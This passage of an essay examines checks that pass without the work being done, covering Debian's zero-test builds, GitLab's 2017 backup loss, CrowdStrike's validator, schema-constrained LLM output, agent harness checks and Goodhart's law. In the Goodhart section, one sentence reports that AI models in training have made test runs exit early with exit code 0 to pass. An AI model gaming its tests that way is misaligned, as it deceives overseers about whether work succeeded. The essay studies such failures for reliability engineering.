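A stricter test runner also has no effect if the program that calls it ignores its exit code. Debian's build tool at first ignored exit code 5 (no tests ran) to make the move to Python 3.12 easier. Véronneau (2022), in *pybuild*, had already asked for the tool to treat a run of zero tests as a failure. In September 2024 the Debian developer Stefano Rivera rebuilt 6,440 packages with a version that did so. Of these, 1,483 failed, and 1,124 of the failures had "NO TESTS RAN" in their logs, so about 17% of the rebuilt packages had been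 passing a test step that ran no tests.

Another developer, Julian Gilbey, guessed that most of the 1,124 packages had never had tests, and Rivera replied that this was almost certainly true, so the figure does not show what share of packages had lost their tests. The build tool tries `unittest` when a package specifies nothing else, including when the package has no tests. In Rivera's second, rougher count, 1,561 packages used this default, and about 1,140 of them ran no tests. Rivera suggested that packages might opt in to the stricter rule. The log above is from a year later and used Python 3.13, whose test runner returns exit code 5 when no tests run, so the surrounding tools must still have been discarding the code.

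Developers of Ubuntu, an operating system based on Debian, judged a similar case differently. Their package-testing tool returned exit code 8 for a package without tests. In *Code review comment for lp:~pwlars/uci-engine/tr-pass-no-tests*, Junque relays a colleague's explanation that they usually treated this as a failure because it often happened when there was a packaging mistake.

Fixing a test job that runs no tests may not restore any testing. Kulkarni, in *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure*, reports that one Ubuntu package's test job had run no tests for at least three releases, and had passed until Python 3.12 made it fail. When Kulkarni tried running the package's tests, many seemed to fail. Ubuntu released a fix that disabled the job, which removed the false pass but left the package no better tested.

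A rule that fails the build when no tests run would still pass a run of one test out of 400. A section of Jeon's gate passed after running only six of its eight checks. Jeon's repair compares the number of checks that ran with the expected number, which it takes from the check definitions so that adding a check raises it. The repair also adds a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed on the same six out of eight that had been passing. Jeon recommends testing any gate on an input in which every case fails to run, because a rule that counts violations will find none and pass.

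A security scanner with no rules passes everything in the same way. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) describes a scanner that searched code for passwords and confidential terms before its author could commit the code, meaning record it in the project's history. A helper program supplied the search patterns, through this line:

```
eval "$(python3 helper.py)"
```

The line runs the helper and then executes whatever the helper prints. The helper needed an extra library, which was missing from one of the three copies of Python on the machine. When that copy ran, the helper failed and printed no patterns. Bash treats executing an empty string as a success, so the scanner ran with no patterns to search for, found nothing and allowed the commit. The error message appeared on the screen, but nobody saw it at the time. In everyday use a different copy of Python ran, and the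 scanner worked.

The author repaired the line so that the scanner now checks the helper's exit code, requires a marker showing that the helper reached the end of its output, and rejects an empty list of patterns. The scanner still had a second flaw. It used `grep` to remove permitted matches from its findings, followed by `|| true`, which turns any nonzero exit code into zero. This hid the difference between 1, which `grep` returns if no lines are left, and 2, which it returns if an error occurs. A badly written exception could therefore erase every finding.

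### Failure notices that never arrive

A correct nonzero code is useful only if someone hears about it. Many operators set up their jobs to send a message only on failure, so they take silence as success. GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost customer data this way on January 31, 2017. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (GitLab, 2017) gives the fullest account.

GitLab.com kept its data in a primary database, with a secondary server that continuously copied it and could take over from it. That evening, heavy load made the secondary fall so far behind that copying stopped. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and run a tool that copies everything again. The tool hung without useful output. It was waiting for the primary, as it normally does, but the engineers working on the problem didn't know that. At about 23:30 UTC, one of them tried to clear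 the directory again but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing the mistake, but by then it had deleted around 300 GB.

GitLab had four procedures for recovering data:

| Procedure | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Daily database dump with `pg_dump`, stored at Amazon | Backup | No dumps in storage |
| Daily snapshot of the database disk | Copying data to a test system | Working; the latest scheduled snapshot was almost 24 hours old |
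| Daily disk snapshots at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure | Restoring whole disks | Off for the database servers |
| Copying to the secondary server | Taking over if the primary fails | Stopped, with the data gone from both servers |

The dumps had failed because the database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but the backup job used `pg_dump` from version 9.2, which stops with an error if the database is newer. GitLab's software supported both versions and chose between them by looking for a version file in the database's data directory. The backup job ran on a different server, which had no such directory, so the software defaulted to 9.2.

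`pg_dump` did report its error, and the scheduler was set to email the staff when a job failed. But GitLab used DMARC, a standard that lets receiving mail servers reject messages whose sending domain can't be verified. The scheduler's emails lacked the required signature, so the receiving server rejected them, and the staff heard nothing and believed that the backups were working. GitLab had also left Azure snapshots off for the database servers, partly because it assumed its other backups were enough.

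GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot by hand at about 17:20, for an unrelated experiment that needed recent data. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a full day of changes instead of about six hours. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system used slow, cheap disks. GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. The code repositories were stored separately and survived.

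Retellings of the incident disagree partly because GitLab published two accounts. The day after the deletion, GitLab (2017) wrote that none of five backup and replication techniques had been working reliably or set up at all, and that the dumps seemed to be files of only a few bytes. The postmortem, published nine days later, lists four procedures and reports that the snapshots worked as intended and that there were no dump files at all. The first account ends the period of lost data at 23:25 UTC, while the postmortem ends it at 23:30 in one place and midnight in another.

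GitLab concluded that its backups weren't tested because nobody was responsible for them. It planned automated restore tests and set up a public page showing the age of the latest dump. If dumps stop being made, the page shows that age rising, even if no failure notice gets through.

### How often does it happen?

The largest study of jobs that succeed without doing their work measures them indirectly, through reruns. In *On the Illusion of Success*, Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025) examined 142,387 build jobs from 81 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. Developers had rerun 11% of the successful jobs without changing the code. Developers at TELUS confirmed that they do this when they suspect a job did not do its work. More than a third of these reruns came over 24 hours later, whereas developers typically reran failed jobs within 15 minutes, which suggests that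 they often notice the problem late when a job is marked successful.

The 11% is not a false-pass rate. It could be too high as an estimate of silent failures, because developers can have other reasons to repeat a successful job, such as installing the same version again. It could also be too low, because nobody reruns a job whose failure went unnoticed.

To learn about causes, the researchers also read 92 public reports of build jobs that failed while showing success. The most common problems were with storing or fetching files passed between jobs (26 reports) and with caches, which keep files for reuse (21). In 17 reports, the build system ignored a nonzero exit code, and in seven it skipped some or all of the job's script. One of the failed jobs was meant to notify staff of failures but did not send its reports, and the only trace was a fragment reading "invalid_blocks" in a log that otherwise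 looked successful. Because the researchers searched for reports of silent failure, these counts reflect what users complain about, not how common each cause is.

### Making zero depend on the result

Exit codes work well when a program's author has defined success as getting the right result instead of just finishing. For example, `diff`, which compares two files, returns 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 or more if it could not read them. Comparing files is all `diff` does, so its exit code shows the result of the job, and a failed comparison can't be mistaken for a match.

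Other programs can follow the same convention. The sales job could return 1 if all forty shops show zero takings on a day when they were open. Schedulers and build systems already act on exit codes, so the company would need no new monitoring software. However, someone would have to keep a list of holidays, and the rule would miss a report in which only half the shops were wrong.

Whoever writes a gate also has to decide which results affect its exit code. Jeon's repaired gate failed when a check did not run, but its exit code still did not depend on whether the detectors found what they were supposed to find. Later work showed that one detector reached its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points, because of a rounding error in unrelated data. If that detector had stopped working, the gate would still have returned zero.

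## What can a schema catch, and what must it miss?

A job that ends with exit code zero usually produces output, such as a file or a message for another program. That program can check the output's form before using it. Many programs exchange data as JSON, a text format that stores a record as named fields with values. A validator can check such a record against a schema, as it did with the sales report, and reject the record if it breaks a rule.

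### One invoice

Suppose a company has a language model read suppliers' invoices and write a record of each for the payment system. A Canadian supplier's invoice of March 3, 2026, lists ten boxes of paper at $24 and two toner cartridges at $85. The correct record is:

```
{ "supplier": "Hill Paper",
  "date": "2026-03-03",
  "currency": "CAD",
  "items": [ {"name": "paper", "quantity": 10, "price": 24},
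             {"name": "toner", "quantity": 2, "price": 85} ],
  "total": 410 }
```

The company's schema, in the widely used language JSON Schema, requires all five fields and restricts their values:

```
{ "type": "object",
  "required": ["supplier", "date", "currency", "items", "total"],
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string"},
    "date":     {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "currency": {"enum": ["CAD", "USD"]},
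    "items":    {"type": "array"},
    "total":    {"type": "number", "minimum": 0} } }
```

Here `enum` introduces a complete list of permitted values, and an `array` is a list. If the model writes `"total": "410 dollars"`, the validator rejects the record, because the value is text and the payment system needs a number. It also rejects a record without a date. (Some validators ignore `format` by default, so the company may have to switch on the check that the date is a real one.)

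The validator accepts each of the following four records, although all of them are wrong.

| Change to the correct record | What is wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `"items": []` | The list is empty | A stricter schema, with `"minItems": 1` |
| `"total": 140` | The items add up to 410 | A short program that does the sum |
| `"date": "2026-02-03"` | The date is from another invoice | Comparison with this invoice |
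| `"currency": "USD"` | The software enters USD in every record, whatever the invoice | Comparison with the invoice |

The empty list and the wrong total are visible in the record, so a richer rule can catch them. JSON Schema can't compare a total with a sum, but a few lines of code can. The rule would have to allow for tax, shipping and discounts, or it would reject good records. It would still pass a record in which the model misread a price and wrote a total to match.

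The wrong date and the wrong currency look normal, since February 3 is a real date and many invoices are in U.S. dollars. If a company with Canadian suppliers finds USD in all of its last 400 records, it has reason to suspect errors, but it still needs the invoices to tell which records are wrong. Even a record that matches its invoice perfectly can lead to a wrong payment if the paper it bills for never arrived, and only the company's delivery records would reveal that.

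### When a model can write only valid text

Developers can also enforce a schema while a language model is writing. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In *constrained decoding*, a program blocks every token that would break the schema and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes the technique's rapid spread to the needs of the receiving software, which often can't recover from malformed text.

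Suppose the model has just written `"total":` in the invoice record. It gives a probability of 50% to 410, 20% to 140, and 30% to a quotation mark, which would begin a text value such as "410 dollars". The schema rules out the quotation mark. The two permitted tokens add up to 70%, so rescaling them to 100% gives 71% for 410 and 29% for 140.

Without the constraint, the validator would have rejected 30% of the records, and 71% of those it passed would have been right. With the constraint, it passes every record, and 71% are right. The model now gives the right answer more often, but because every record passes, a pass gives no information about whether a record is right.

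Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of the first half of this result. Take a fixed prompt and a fixed line of reasoning before the answer. Let *P*(*Y*) be the probability that the unconstrained model gives the answer *Y*, and let *Z*₁ to *Z*ₜ be the combined probability of the permitted tokens at each step of writing it. If the schema permits *Y*, its probability under the constraint is

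*P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ).

*Z* is never greater than one, so the constraint never makes a permitted right answer less likely. But the same formula applies to every wrong answer that fits the schema.

All this assumes that the model finishes its output, but a length limit can cut a record off in the middle. A service may also reject the schema. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tested extraction from long documents, models given a résumé schema in the prompt produced valid records in 26 of 42 attempts. In their enforcement modes, all three providers rejected the schema, so none of the 42 attempts succeeded, although that failure is easy to notice.

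### How often valid records are wrong

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 language models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with a known correct one. On 5,000 records from written sources, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only about 82.5% of its values matched, and about 48.6% of its records matched in full. By these figures, more than 99% of the records that contained a mismatch still followed the schema.

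Some of those mismatches would be harmless, since the scoring marks "United States" wrong where the answer key has "American", and marks correct items wrong if they are in a different order. Others are more serious. In a meeting about a product, the participants gave its target market as people aged 15 to 35, and one model wrote "25 to 35". On meeting transcripts, the hardest sources, the best model followed the schema in 86.0% of records but matched only 23.7% of the values. Current systems may do better, because the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and several labs have since released stronger models.

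Three further studies compared models with and without an enforced schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) gave five small models 14 tasks, such as extracting the prices from a receipt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models called the right function with the right arguments. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) used short problems and a calendar task. The columns for right answers use each study's own score.

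| Task and model | Valid, schema not enforced | Valid, schema enforced | Right, not enforced | Right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan: 14 tasks, Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Verma: function calls, Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Verma: function calls, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Ray: short problems, three small models | 61.5% | 100% | 19.7% | 11.0% |
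| Ray: calendar, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 48.0% |

With the schema enforced, all five rows show 100% validity, but the share of correct answers ranges from 11% to 98.6%, so a developer who tracked only validity could not tell these systems apart.

Enforcing a schema helps most when form is the only thing wrong. On the receipt task in Chavan's study, two models read the prices correctly but wrote them as text, and enforcement raised their scores from zero to perfect. Another task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one action. A different model produced both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That output still earned full marks for correctness, because the study's measure checked only that each required part was present.

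In Ray's calendar task, the model had to turn requests into calendar entries. It got 183 of 200 entries right when the format was described only in the prompt, and 96 of 200 when the schema was enforced. All 400 entries were valid. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration.

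The proof that a constraint can't make a permitted right answer less likely assumes that the prompt stays the same and that the constraint permits the exact text the model would otherwise have written. If both assumptions had held in the calendar task, the model should have kept nearly all of its 183 right answers. One assumption probably failed, for example because the enforced format put the fields in a different order. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most reported losses to differences of this kind, and found no such harm when they matched the prompts and formats.

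Lee and colleagues also attribute more of the lost accuracy to requesting a format in the prompt than to enforcing it. In six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Letting the open models reason freely before putting their answers into the required format recovered most of their loss.

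### The CrowdStrike crash

Validation can also fail because the schema is wrong about the program that will use the data. On July 19, 2024, an update to the security software Falcon crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024), even though an automatic validator had passed it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what the validator had checked.

Falcon runs a program on each computer, called the sensor, that looks for signs of an attack. Between software releases, the company sends the sensors small files of detection rules. Each rule contains patterns that the sensor compares with data from the computer. In February 2024, a release added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 input values for rules of this type, but the sensor's code supplied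 only 20.

The company's Content Validator compared each new rules file with the definitions file, so its check was also based on 21 values. The error stayed hidden for months because the early files had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look up a value for it. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there.

One of the two rules the company added on July 19 had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory past its end. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

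CrowdStrike's preliminary review, which Publicnow (2024) reposted, gives three reasons for releasing the file: a test in March, trust in the validator's checks, and the success of earlier files. None of these seemingly independent reasons involved a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator correctly reported that the file fit the definitions.

CrowdStrike made several changes:

- The tool that builds the sensor now checks that the number of values supplied matches the definition.
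- The sensor now supplies 21 values and confirms that a value exists before reading it.
- The validator at first allowed only wildcards in the 21st field. The company also planned a check for rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies.
- Automated tests now try a specific pattern in every field, and the company tests each new rule, not just the first of its type.
- New rules go to a small group of computers first and reach more only if no problems appear.

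Two of these changes, the count in the build tool and the stricter validator, are better form checks. Counting the fields on both sides would have caught this mismatch before release. Running a new rule in a real sensor can also catch errors that nobody has thought to check for.

### Where form checks work best

The best evidence for form checks comes from *SilentProbe*, which tested requests to commercial web services. These services accept parameters such as a person's job level or employer size. Some services publish the permitted values in a schema, and others describe them only in prose.

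In a people-search service, a request with the job level "vp" and the company size "51,200" (51 to 200 employees) returned 28,417 results. The same request with "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none. A request with "vp" and the size written as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. All these requests returned a success status code. A caller who wrote "vice_president" would have concluded that there were no vice presidents at companies of that size, and one who wrote "51-200" would have received a long list that ignored the size limit.

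The researchers turned this comparison into an automatic test. For each parameter, they sent a request without it, a request with a valid value, and several with an altered one, such as a synonym, a different spelling or a number out of range. They then compared the number of results and the first five rows:

- If the altered request got the same results as the valid one, the service had understood it.
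- If it got an error, the failure was honest.
- If it succeeded with no results, with the same results as the request without the parameter, or with some other set, the failure was silent.

They also sent the request without the parameter twice, and excluded services whose results changed by themselves.

| Where the rule about permitted values appeared | Honest error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
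| In the schema, where a program can check it | 111 | 0 |
| Only in prose | 17 | 44 |

The table counts altered requests. The paper sometimes calls them parameters, but it scored 219 requests to 71 parameters, and the services understood the other 47 correctly. An appendix shows the same pattern, with silent failures in 0 of 122 and 64 of 82 cases. Its totals are larger, apparently because it includes requests that the main analysis excluded.

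In 110 of the 111 cases, the wrong request never reached the service. The researchers sent everything through Monid, an intermediary that rejects requests that don't fit the service's schema. The result shows that an ordinary form check stopped every wrong request that broke a rule in the schema, while nearly three-quarters of those that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. It doesn't show that services with good schemas handle errors well themselves.

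Adding the missing rule to the schema also helped the AI models that write the requests. One service accepts at least 18 names for a person's department but gives only "executive" as an example. Twelve models tried to search by department, and all 88 attempts failed silently. After the researchers added the list of accepted names to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed silently. The list helped here mainly by showing the models what to write. Rejections also help, because the intermediary's error messages listed the permitted values, whereas the services' own messages indicated only that the input was invalid.

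Such rules are rare. The same researchers examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services and found that only 15.2% had any rule that a program could check. About 40% of the descriptions stated in prose at least one rule that was missing from the schema.

People with ties to Monid wrote the paper, and they could test only services available through it. Many of the requests went to the same few services, and three of these account for more than half of the silent failures in the appendix. The figure of 44 of 61 is therefore a rough guide to other services at best.

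A schema also can't catch a permitted value that is wrong for the task. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" cars in all 23 attempts. The service accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned, but its description mentioned only "used" and "new". A validator with the full list would still have accepted "used". Publishing the full list solved the problem only because the models then chose the right term.

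### Testing whether a reply answers the request

The reply with 160,884 search results was well formed, but it answered a question the user had not asked. A validator that checks only the reply can't detect this error, but further requests to the same service sometimes reveal it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a system built on this idea. SilentGuard runs in the *harness*, the code that carries out an AI agent's requests and returns the replies. It tests *invariants*, relations that must hold if the service has applied the filters correctly.

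Suppose an agent asks a catalog how many samples come from tumors and have passed quality control. SilentGuard also requests the number of tumor samples that have not passed, and the number of all tumor samples. The counts must satisfy

*N*(tumor and passed) + *N*(tumor and not passed) = *N*(tumor).

If the true counts are 30, 90 and 120, the two sides agree, since 30 + 90 = 120. If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 each time, and the two sides are 240 and 120. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the request, which takes two extra requests per condition.

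For a list, SilentGuard checks that every record meets the filter, no record appears twice, and the length matches the reported total. If a request has only one filter, SilentGuard changes the filter's value and checks whether the count changes. It also rejects any request that uses a parameter name that isn't in the service's published list, which is a form check on the request. When a count fails the test twice, the harness withholds it, and the agent must either find a count that passes or answer that it can't determine one.

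Faults of this kind are common in real services. The researchers sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 mishandled at least one without reporting an error. Most ignored a misnamed filter. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225.

The main test used a catalog of 400 invented records with six kinds of fault built in. Without SilentGuard, agents running on seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault and a correct count in 16.4%. With SilentGuard, they gave a wrong count in 1.7% of these runs and a correct count in 2.4%, and in 95.8% they answered that they could not determine the count. In runs without a fault, they were right 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard. On three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

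Withholding the number mattered as much as detecting the fault. When the harness only attached a warning to a count that failed the check, the warning made little difference. The agents usually reported the number anyway, and 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. Telling the agents they could answer "cannot be determined" cut the wrong answers after a warning to 18.2%, though the figure ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

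The sums can also agree when the counts are wrong. Suppose a service matches only the beginning of a word, so that a search for "tumor" also finds "tumor-adjacent" tissue. The samples with and without the condition still add up to the total, so the invariant holds. The researchers later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

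On real services, most of the benefit came from the simplest check, which tests only parameter names. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public databases with one filter name changed. Without protection, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, and the name check alone reduced it to 21.0%. With SilentGuard, 69.5% of the answers were correct. The agents recovered more often than in the invented catalog, probably because the rejection usually listed the valid names.

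The parameter check missed errors where the name was right but the value was wrong. In another test, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, gave the wrong date format. The service silently ignored dates in that format, and with the parameter check alone every answer was wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers to 20.0% by changing the date and checking whether the count changed, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. In the remaining 77.1% of cases, the agents gave no count.

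## Is it Goodhart's law when nobody is gaming the check?

Most of the failures described so far look like Goodhart's law, except that nobody was trying to satisfy the check. ZooKeeper's pings continued during its outage because they ran on a separate thread, and Debian packages passed because the build tool accepted a test run that contained no tests. The name matters because it suggests a remedy, which is to change what people are rewarded for. That may help if their efforts to pass have spoiled the check, but it won't if the check could never detect the fault.

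### Three versions of the law

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Suppose a central bank sees that prices rise faster when a certain measure of the money supply grows, so it begins to hold that measure down. Banks and their customers may switch to kinds of money that the measure leaves out, and the measure then stops predicting how fast prices rise.

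The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in the 1970s. The more people use a number to make decisions, he wrote, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. His example was school tests, which can show fairly well what pupils know until high scores become the goal of teaching. The scores then become less informative, and the teaching gets worse.

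The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating a sentence by Keith Hoskin, who wrote about accountability.

Goodhart and Campbell both require pressure on the measure. Strathern's sentence leaves this condition out, so becoming a target seems to be enough. Any team that wants its health check to stay green has made the check a target in a weak sense, so nearly every check would fall under the law on Strathern's wording. Goodhart's wording would require showing that someone put pressure on the check and that its relationship to the function it was meant to track then weakened.

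Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) warn in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have used the term so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Optimization here includes selecting whatever scores well.

### Four ways to lose the relationship

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the user of a proxy, called the *regulator*, accepts every system state in which the proxy reaches a threshold. A release gate works the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the proxy can then diverge from the goal.

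*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a program and releases the one that passes the most tests, but some tests fail at random when the machine is busy. The winning version is probably good, and probably also lucky. In the simplest model, the proxy *M* is the goal *G* plus a random error. If both follow a normal distribution and we measure each from its average, the expected value of the goal for a given score *m* is

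*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(error)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and luck vary equally, half of the winner's lead is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The two views are compatible: the team can discount the winner's score, but it still can't tell which of its versions were lucky.

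*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy used to work. Suppose a load balancer sends each request to the server that has been answering fastest. Working servers take 50 to 200 milliseconds, and among them a fast answer is a good sign. A server that has lost its database returns an error page in 2 milliseconds, so the load balancer sends it most of the traffic. *Embedded Agency* points out that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than noise.

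The size of the possible errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same simple model, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the law is very weak. But if very large errors are common enough (that is, the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. Speed measurements can have such errors, because a program that skips its work can finish a thousand times faster than one that does it.

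In *causal Goodhart*, the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. When a database slows down, waiting requests pile up in a server's memory and customers get errors, so high memory use is a useful warning. An engineer sets up a program that restarts any server using more than 90% of its memory. Memory use falls, but the database is still slow and customers still get errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes pupils' test scores.

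*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a company pays a hosting firm according to how often one status page loads, and the firm moves that page to a separate, very reliable machine. Manheim and Garrabrant model this kind of incentive by adding the regulator's proxy to the second party's existing goals. They name one version after a story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Reward hacking by AI models can be extremal or adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considered the models it tested too weak to actively manipulate their proxy, but AI models in training have since made test runs exit early with exit code 0.

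Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is gaming the proxy, because only its adversarial variant requires gaming. A stalled program is still hard to classify as a case of the law, though, because it puts no optimization pressure on its health check.

### The case against the name

The argument that such failures are not Goodhart's law has four premises:

1. The law describes a collapse, so the check must once have tracked the target function better than it does now.
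2. In many certification failures nothing of the kind happened. A blocked write would have left ZooKeeper's pings running on the first day of use too.
3. Optimization has to cause the collapse, and a thread that is waiting for a lock optimizes nothing.
4. Testers already have words for the problem. A check has poor *validity* if it doesn't measure what its users think it measures, and poor *coverage* if it can detect only a small share of the possible faults.

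This diagnosis also leads to the right repair, which for ZooKeeper's users was a check that tried to write a record. The usual defenses against gaming (keeping the measure secret, changing it often or attaching less reward to it) would not have helped them.

The second premise is the weak one because it treats the correlation between check and function as a fixed property of the check. That correlation also depends on which faults are present, so it can collapse when the mix of faults changes, even if nobody has changed the check or the program.

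### The case for the name

When a fault trips the check, someone fixes it, but a fault that doesn't trip the check stays until someone notices the damage. The faults present at any moment are therefore mostly ones the check misses, much as the bacteria left after a course of antibiotics are mostly resistant. This happens even when nobody is gaming the check. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss repair, but they count evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure.

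Some assumed numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 equally harmful faults occur. Eighty trip the check and last one hour each. Twenty don't, and last 100 hours each. The system is then broken for

80 × 1 + 20 × 100 = 2,080 hours,

and the check passes during 2,000 of them, or about 96%, although it catches 80% of faults.

The figure depends on how much longer undetected faults last than detected ones. If undetected faults lasted ten hours instead of 100, the check would pass during 71% of the broken hours. With the original durations, even a check that caught 99% of faults would pass during about half of the broken hours. One hundred hours is a reasonable assumption, since developers took a median of more than six days to diagnose the critical partial failures that Lou and colleagues examined.

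The next table compares this system with one in which nobody acts on the check, so all 100 faults last 100 hours. It assumes that each system runs for 100,000 hours, with no overlapping faults and no false alarms. The correlation in the last row would be 1 if the check failed exactly when the system was broken, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

| | Nobody acts on the check | Operators repair what it detects |
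|---|---|---|
| Broken hours in which the check fails | 8,000 | 80 |
| Broken hours in which the check passes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of broken hours in which the check passes | 20% | 96% |
| Chance that the system is broken when the check passes | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Correlation between a failing check and a broken system | 0.88 | 0.19 |

In the last row, operators used a statistical regularity for control and it collapsed, which fits Goodhart's 1975 sentence almost word for word. But the collapse did no harm. The check passes during the same 2,000 broken hours in both systems, and a pass is slightly more reliable in the system with repairs. If the operators stopped acting on the check because of Goodhart's law, the system would be broken for 7,920 more hours, and the check would still miss the same 2,000.

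Someone who reviews the broken hours in the repaired system will find that the check passed during nearly all of them, and may wrongly conclude that the check is useless, although it has cut the broken time by 79%. An operator who has seen only the 80 detected faults may make the opposite mistake and believe that faults never last more than an hour.

Over a longer period, repair can also lower the share of faults that the check catches, because developers often remove the causes of the faults they know about. Suppose that 100 faults occur in the first year and the check can detect 80 of them. If developers halve the number of detectable faults each year and never learn about the others, the detectable faults fall to 40 in the second year and 20 in the third, while the undetectable ones stay at 20 a year. The total falls from 100 to 40, but the share that the check catches also falls, from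 80% to 67% to 50%.

In both calculations, repair removes faults that the check detects and adds none that it misses. Repair can also create false passes if people stop working as soon as the check passes. Suppose each attempt to repair a broken service has a 60% chance of fixing it, a 10% chance of leaving it broken but passing the check, and a 30% chance of leaving it failing the check. If an engineer keeps trying until the check passes, the chance of ending with a broken service that passes is 10 in 70, or about 14%, compared with 10% after a single attempt. The extra attempts fix most of the services that were still failing the check, but leave some of them broken and passing.

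People have reasons to stop a repair once a check passes. An engineer on night duty can go back to bed, and a manager can report that the outage is over. An automatic repair program stops because it is written to. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff ended their repair when the startup diagnostics passed, although the alarm program was still frozen. None of them was gaming the diagnostics, but they were working toward a pass, which is a kind of optimization.

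### Three cases

A watchdog timer that a timer interrupt keeps resetting was never a valid check on the main program. If someone had stopped the program on the day of installation, the resets would have continued. There was no relationship to collapse, so Goodhart's law is the wrong name for this failure. Selection explains only which faults last. A hang that also stops the interrupt triggers a restart within a fraction of a second, so the hangs that persist are the ones that leave the interrupt running.

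A check can also stop being valid when the system changes. If a Debian package's tests move to a different folder, the build can still pass without running them, so a pass no longer shows that the tests succeeded. The check has decayed, but nobody moved the tests in order to pass. Since optimization didn't cause the decay, this isn't a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, and *drift* is a better word for it. Selection comes in afterward, because silent failures last longer than visible ones. If the move had made the build fail, the maintainers would have noticed at once, whereas one Ubuntu package ran no tests for at least three releases.

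In the remaining case, staff learn to satisfy the measure. The American bank Wells Fargo tracked how many products its employees sold to existing customers. CUSO Magazine's *the monster lurking in your data* (2021) quotes the bank's investigation, which found that a distorted sales culture and aggressive management had created pressure to sell customers products they didn't want or need and, in some cases, to open accounts without authorization. Those accounts existed, so the sales count was accurate, but it no longer showed whether customers wanted the bank's services. This is Goodhart's law in the full sense, and Campbell's law too, because the pressure damaged the bank's sales practices as well as the measure. A better count might have helped for a while, but employees under the same pressure could have learned to satisfy it too.

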